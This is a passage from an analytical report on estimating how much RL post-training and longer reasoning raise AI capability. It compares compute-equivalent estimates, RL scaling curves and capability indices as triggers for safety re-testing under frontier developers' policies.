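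Ho and Berg also used two maths tests, MATH level 5 and a mock version of AIME, and compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains were equivalent to using 1 to 100 times as much compute, with a central estimate of about 10 times. They thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts.

A ninefold gain would have set off the original triggers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. However, the full range runs from no change at all to more than three successive fourfold increases. Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain, for several reasons:

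- Few companies have released enough comparable models to fit a curve. There were too few data points for DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok, and no compute estimates for Gemini.
- The pairs may not differ only in reasoning training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may contain other changes, and o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.
- Newer GPT models also benefited from better pretraining methods. This makes the baseline curve look steeper than compute alone would make it, so the estimates may be too low.

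DeepSeek would be a poor test case even with more data, because V3 had learned partly from an earlier version of R1 built on an older base model. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning training before the released version of R1 existed.

The gain also varied with the task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, such as tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken, but it raised scores on most of the others by more than five points.

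Reasoning models also write much longer answers, so part of the gain comes from extra computation each time someone uses the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with its "extended thinking" switched off, which let Ho and Berg separate the two effects. They attributed roughly half the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Because these gains multiply, each half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2. If only the training half counted, it would set off a twofold trigger but not a fourfold or sixfold one.

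### Ord's comparison at equal answer length

Even that split may overstate training's contribution, because with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord reanalysed Epoch AI's data to correct for this. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, found a roughly straight line, and extended it back to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The gap between the line and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at that length is what training added, and the rise along the line is what longer thinking added.

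| Test | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The straight line can't continue forever, because scores can't exceed 100%. Ord said that even with an S-shaped trend, training accounted for by far the smaller share of the gain. He concluded that most of the benefit of reasoning models requires extra compute for every answer, because they may write up to 30 times as many tokens.

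Critics answered that the older model could not have used those extra tokens well. They argued that RL raises the level at which further thinking stops helping, so its value shows up mainly in long answers. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive, but he argued that most of the gain must be paid for each time the model is used, rather than once by the developer during training. According to Ord, Josh You of Epoch AI had argued instead that the jump in answer length was a one-off and that later gains would come from more RL.

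The two sides are partly measuring different things. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet were to gain only 2 points on MATH level 5 when allowed 30 times as many tokens, training would account for 6 of the 34 points gained overall if measured at the shorter length, and 32 if measured at the longer one. Ord's data do not include the older model at the longer length, so they don't show how much of the gain needed RL. In DeepSeek's test of GPT-4o, a vote over 64 attempts added only about four points on AIME, which suggests that extra computation without RL may achieve little.

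For re-testing, the total gain matters more than how much of it comes from training and how much from longer answers. An attacker can pay for long answers, so a tester should compare the old and new models at the largest thinking budget an attacker could afford. If a developer later raises that budget without further training, the old test may no longer cover the model.

### What ten times more RL is worth

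Later in October, Ord estimated how much a developer gains by scaling up its existing RL. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in thinking raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore needed about twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, so ten times the RL is worth about three times the thinking. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this pattern, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in RL.

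Ord then used earlier estimates that a model needs 1,000 times as much thinking to match a hundredfold increase in training compute. Together, the two steps imply that RL compute must increase a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. In general, the equivalent increase in pretraining compute is the cube root of the increase in RL compute, so the tenfold rise from o1 to o3 was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 2.2.

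One critic thought this too pessimistic. Models tend to write longer answers as RL proceeds, so each update costs more. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, a hundredfold increase in compute buys only ten times as many updates. Developers can limit this growth and also improve the training problems, which they had less reason to do while RL was cheap. The critic guessed that the exponent would be 1.5 to 2 instead of Ord's 3:

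| RL increase needed to match ten times the pretraining | Value of ten times the RL | RL increase worth 2 times the pretraining | Worth 4 times | Worth 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold (Ord's exponent of 3) | 2.2-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold | 216-fold |
| 100-fold (exponent of 2) | 3.2-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold | 36-fold |
| 32-fold (exponent of 1.5) | 4.6-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 15-fold |

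With any of these exponents, o3 would have set off OpenAI's original twofold trigger. It would have reached Anthropic's fourfold trigger only with the lowest exponent, and would not have reached Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger with any of them. Ord's own figure is within the earlier range of 1.09 to 2.5 from counting raw compute for the same step. His figure leaves out any gain from the longer answers that more RL makes useful.

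The conversion would be convenient because a developer could apply it before training starts. But Ord derived it from one maths competition and from charts without absolute units, and small errors in each step grow when the exponents are combined. It also doesn't work for a developer's first large RL run, such as those that produced o1 and R1, because an increase from almost nothing has no sensible multiple.

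### Curves fitted to RL runs

A developer with access to its own training logs can do better than a general conversion. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how accuracy rises during RL. They fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

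Take a hypothetical run with a starting accuracy of 25%, a ceiling of 65%, a midpoint of 5,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1.7:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Accuracy | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 45.0% | – |
| 10,000 | 55.6% | 10.6 points |
| 20,000 | 61.5% | 5.9 points |
| 40,000 | 63.9% | 2.4 points |
| 80,000 | 64.6% | 0.7 points |

One doubling of RL compute adds more than 10 points and another adds less than one. A rule that triggers re-testing each time RL compute grows by a fixed multiple would therefore lead to too few tests early in the run and too many late in it.

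In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve to the first half of the run, excluding the earliest steps. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the rest of the run followed it closely. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 1.5 points of one another, so the researchers adopted a margin of 2 points.

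This precision is good, but it applies to one training method on one kind of problem. Khatri and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 maths problems held out from the same collection the models trained on. Some runs with small batches kept improving on those problems while stalling on other tests. Their initial method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so a curve fitted to its early steps would have been of little use. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the accuracy ceiling from 52% to 61%. Counting compute would not capture this advance in method, and a curve fitted before the change would not have predicted it.

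The choice of curve matters outside the fitted range. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, it predicted an eventual accuracy of 100%. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, nevertheless found that a power law worked well for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters:

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

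L is the share of problems the model gets wrong and N is its number of parameters. E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) is the rate at which RL compute removes errors. Tan and colleagues could forecast the rest of a run from its early steps, and they could forecast the 72-billion-parameter model's results from those of smaller models. Larger models learned faster, but k(N) levelled off above 32 billion parameters. Taken literally, the formula implies that errors shrink towards zero with enough compute, whereas Khatri and colleagues' curve levels off at a ceiling.

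*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. Extrapolations to as much as twice the compute were reliable in maths but varied more in coding and planning. Coding is closer than maths to what safety testers worry about, and the tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3 is far more than a doubling.

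Developers can also divide the same amount of RL compute in different ways. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) splits it into generating attempts, updating the model and grading, as Xiaomi's cost breakdown for MiMo-V2.6 does. Wilhelm and Kao trained Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on maths problems, adjusting only small added components and keeping the total budget roughly fixed. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the best runs used about 72% of compute to update the model when rewards came from simple rules, and about 44% when a separate model graded each reasoning step. "Best" here is judged by each system's own rewards, and the best split changed when Wilhelm and Kao used other measures.

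There is little evidence that the split affects ability. The best final accuracy for each type of reward was between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 questions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But Wilhelm and Kao have a good accounting reason to recommend that developers publish all three parts with the total. Otherwise, a regulator comparing two RL runs by FLOP alone could be comparing the compute one developer used for attempts with the compute another used for grading.

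### Putting models on one scale

A capability index avoids compute altogether by combining many tests into one score. Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index with item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. A simple version of the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. An algorithm finds the values that best fit all the available scores at once.

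Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and another 150, and a is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 140 should score 88% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one. If RL raises its capability to 150, the scores become 95% and 50%. The easier test is nearly saturated, so its score rises by only 7 points, compared with 23 on the harder test. A second model tested only on the harder benchmark would also be rated at 150 if it scored 50%. The index can therefore keep measuring gains as older tests saturate, provided that someone keeps adding harder ones.

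Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and the growth of RL, though that does not prove RL caused it. Growth in METR's task horizons also sped up, by 40% from October 2024. If a developer had re-tested after every 4-point gain, the interval between tests would have shortened from six months to just over three with no change to the rule.

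For safety testing, a weakness of a single scale is that it rests on the assumption that one number largely explains a model's performance, while RL can improve some abilities much more than others, as it did for R1. An RL run devoted to hacking might barely raise a model's score on a general index, so a developer would need separate indices for cyberattacks, biology and automated research.

Converting index points back into compute brings back the earlier uncertainty. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with another index. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about 60-fold a year, or by half every two months. The author weighted the capability levels subjectively. The figure also applies to later developers reaching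 a level that others have already reached, and it covers all methods, not just post-training. If the tested company's own unseen gains came at that pace, they would use up the 1.5-fold allowance in Anthropic's original buffer in about five weeks, instead of the four and a half months implied by the company's informal estimate.

### Anthropic's test for a doubled rate

The threshold for automated research in Anthropic's current policy requires the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. The policy explains this in terms of equivalent compute. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the pace therefore means 81-fold growth in one year (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

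The effect on re-testing is large. At the ordinary rate in this example, effective compute triples in six months. At the doubled rate, it grows ninefold in that time, which exceeds Anthropic's original sixfold buffer. The time for a fourfold increase falls from 7.6 months to 3.8.

To judge whether the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic compares it with both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, which excludes cases like the arrival of reasoning models. Progress on Epoch AI's index sped up 1.9-fold after April 2024, while developers were adopting a new training method. If Anthropic took the newer pace of 15 points a year as its baseline, a doubling would require 30 points a year.

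The definition refers to "aggregate capabilities" but doesn't specify a benchmark or index for measuring them. A rate is also harder to measure than a level. If each reading of an index has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two readings has a standard error of about 2.8. Over three months, the ordinary pace would add 3.75 points and the doubled pace 7.5, a gap only slightly larger than the error. After six months the gap would be 7.5 points, which is fairly convincing, but by then effective compute would have grown ninefold in Anthropic's example. The company can also count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed, which shortens the delay but relies on a forecast.

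### Which measure could set off a test?

| Measure | Dependence on the task | Available during training? | Error | Saturation | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-equivalent gain | Very strong | Yes, by testing checkpoints | Public estimates for reasoning models run from 1 to 100 | Fails when the test or baseline curve flattens | Only with scores and compute for a baseline series |
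| Ord's conversion from RL compute | Derived from one maths test | Yes, even beforehand | A tenfold rise is worth 2.2 to 4.6, depending on the exponent | Has no ceiling | Only if the developer discloses its RL compute |
| Curve fitted to an RL run | Strong | Yes, after the early steps | About 2 points on the ceiling in stable maths runs | Estimates the ceiling directly | Not without training logs |
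| Capability index | Weaker, but narrow gains can disappear in it | Yes, if the developer tests checkpoints | Depends on how many tests the model has taken | Needs new, harder tests | Yes, for released models |
| Anthropic's doubled rate | Depends on the index chosen | Only over several months or by forecast | Not specified | Same as the index chosen | Partly, but internal models are hidden |

Whether a compute-equivalent trigger is worth having depends on the error in the estimated gain. A cautious developer would re-test whenever the true gain might have reached the trigger level, k. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of e in either direction, the developer would re-test when it is at least k/e. With a fourfold trigger and the tenfold uncertainty in Ho and Berg's figures, that threshold is 0.4, so every RL run would require full testing, even one that seemed to make the model worse.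 With the 2.6-fold error from a 200-question test, the threshold is about 1.5.

A large developer could reduce the error by training its own baseline series with one unchanged method and evaluating it on several large tests chosen in advance. It would then not have to compare models from different families. But a company often trains its newest model with close to the most compute it has ever used, so C′ lies beyond the end of the baseline curve. Ho and Berg add that the extra pretraining may be purely hypothetical, because there may not be enough data for it.

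The method also fails on some of the tasks that matter most. If the baseline models all score zero at running a cyberattack from start to finish, and the RL-trained model succeeds one time in five, no amount of compute on the baseline curve corresponds to that score. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* gives no compute multiple for many tool-using agents for the same reason. For these tasks, the tester would have to base the trigger on the success rate itself.
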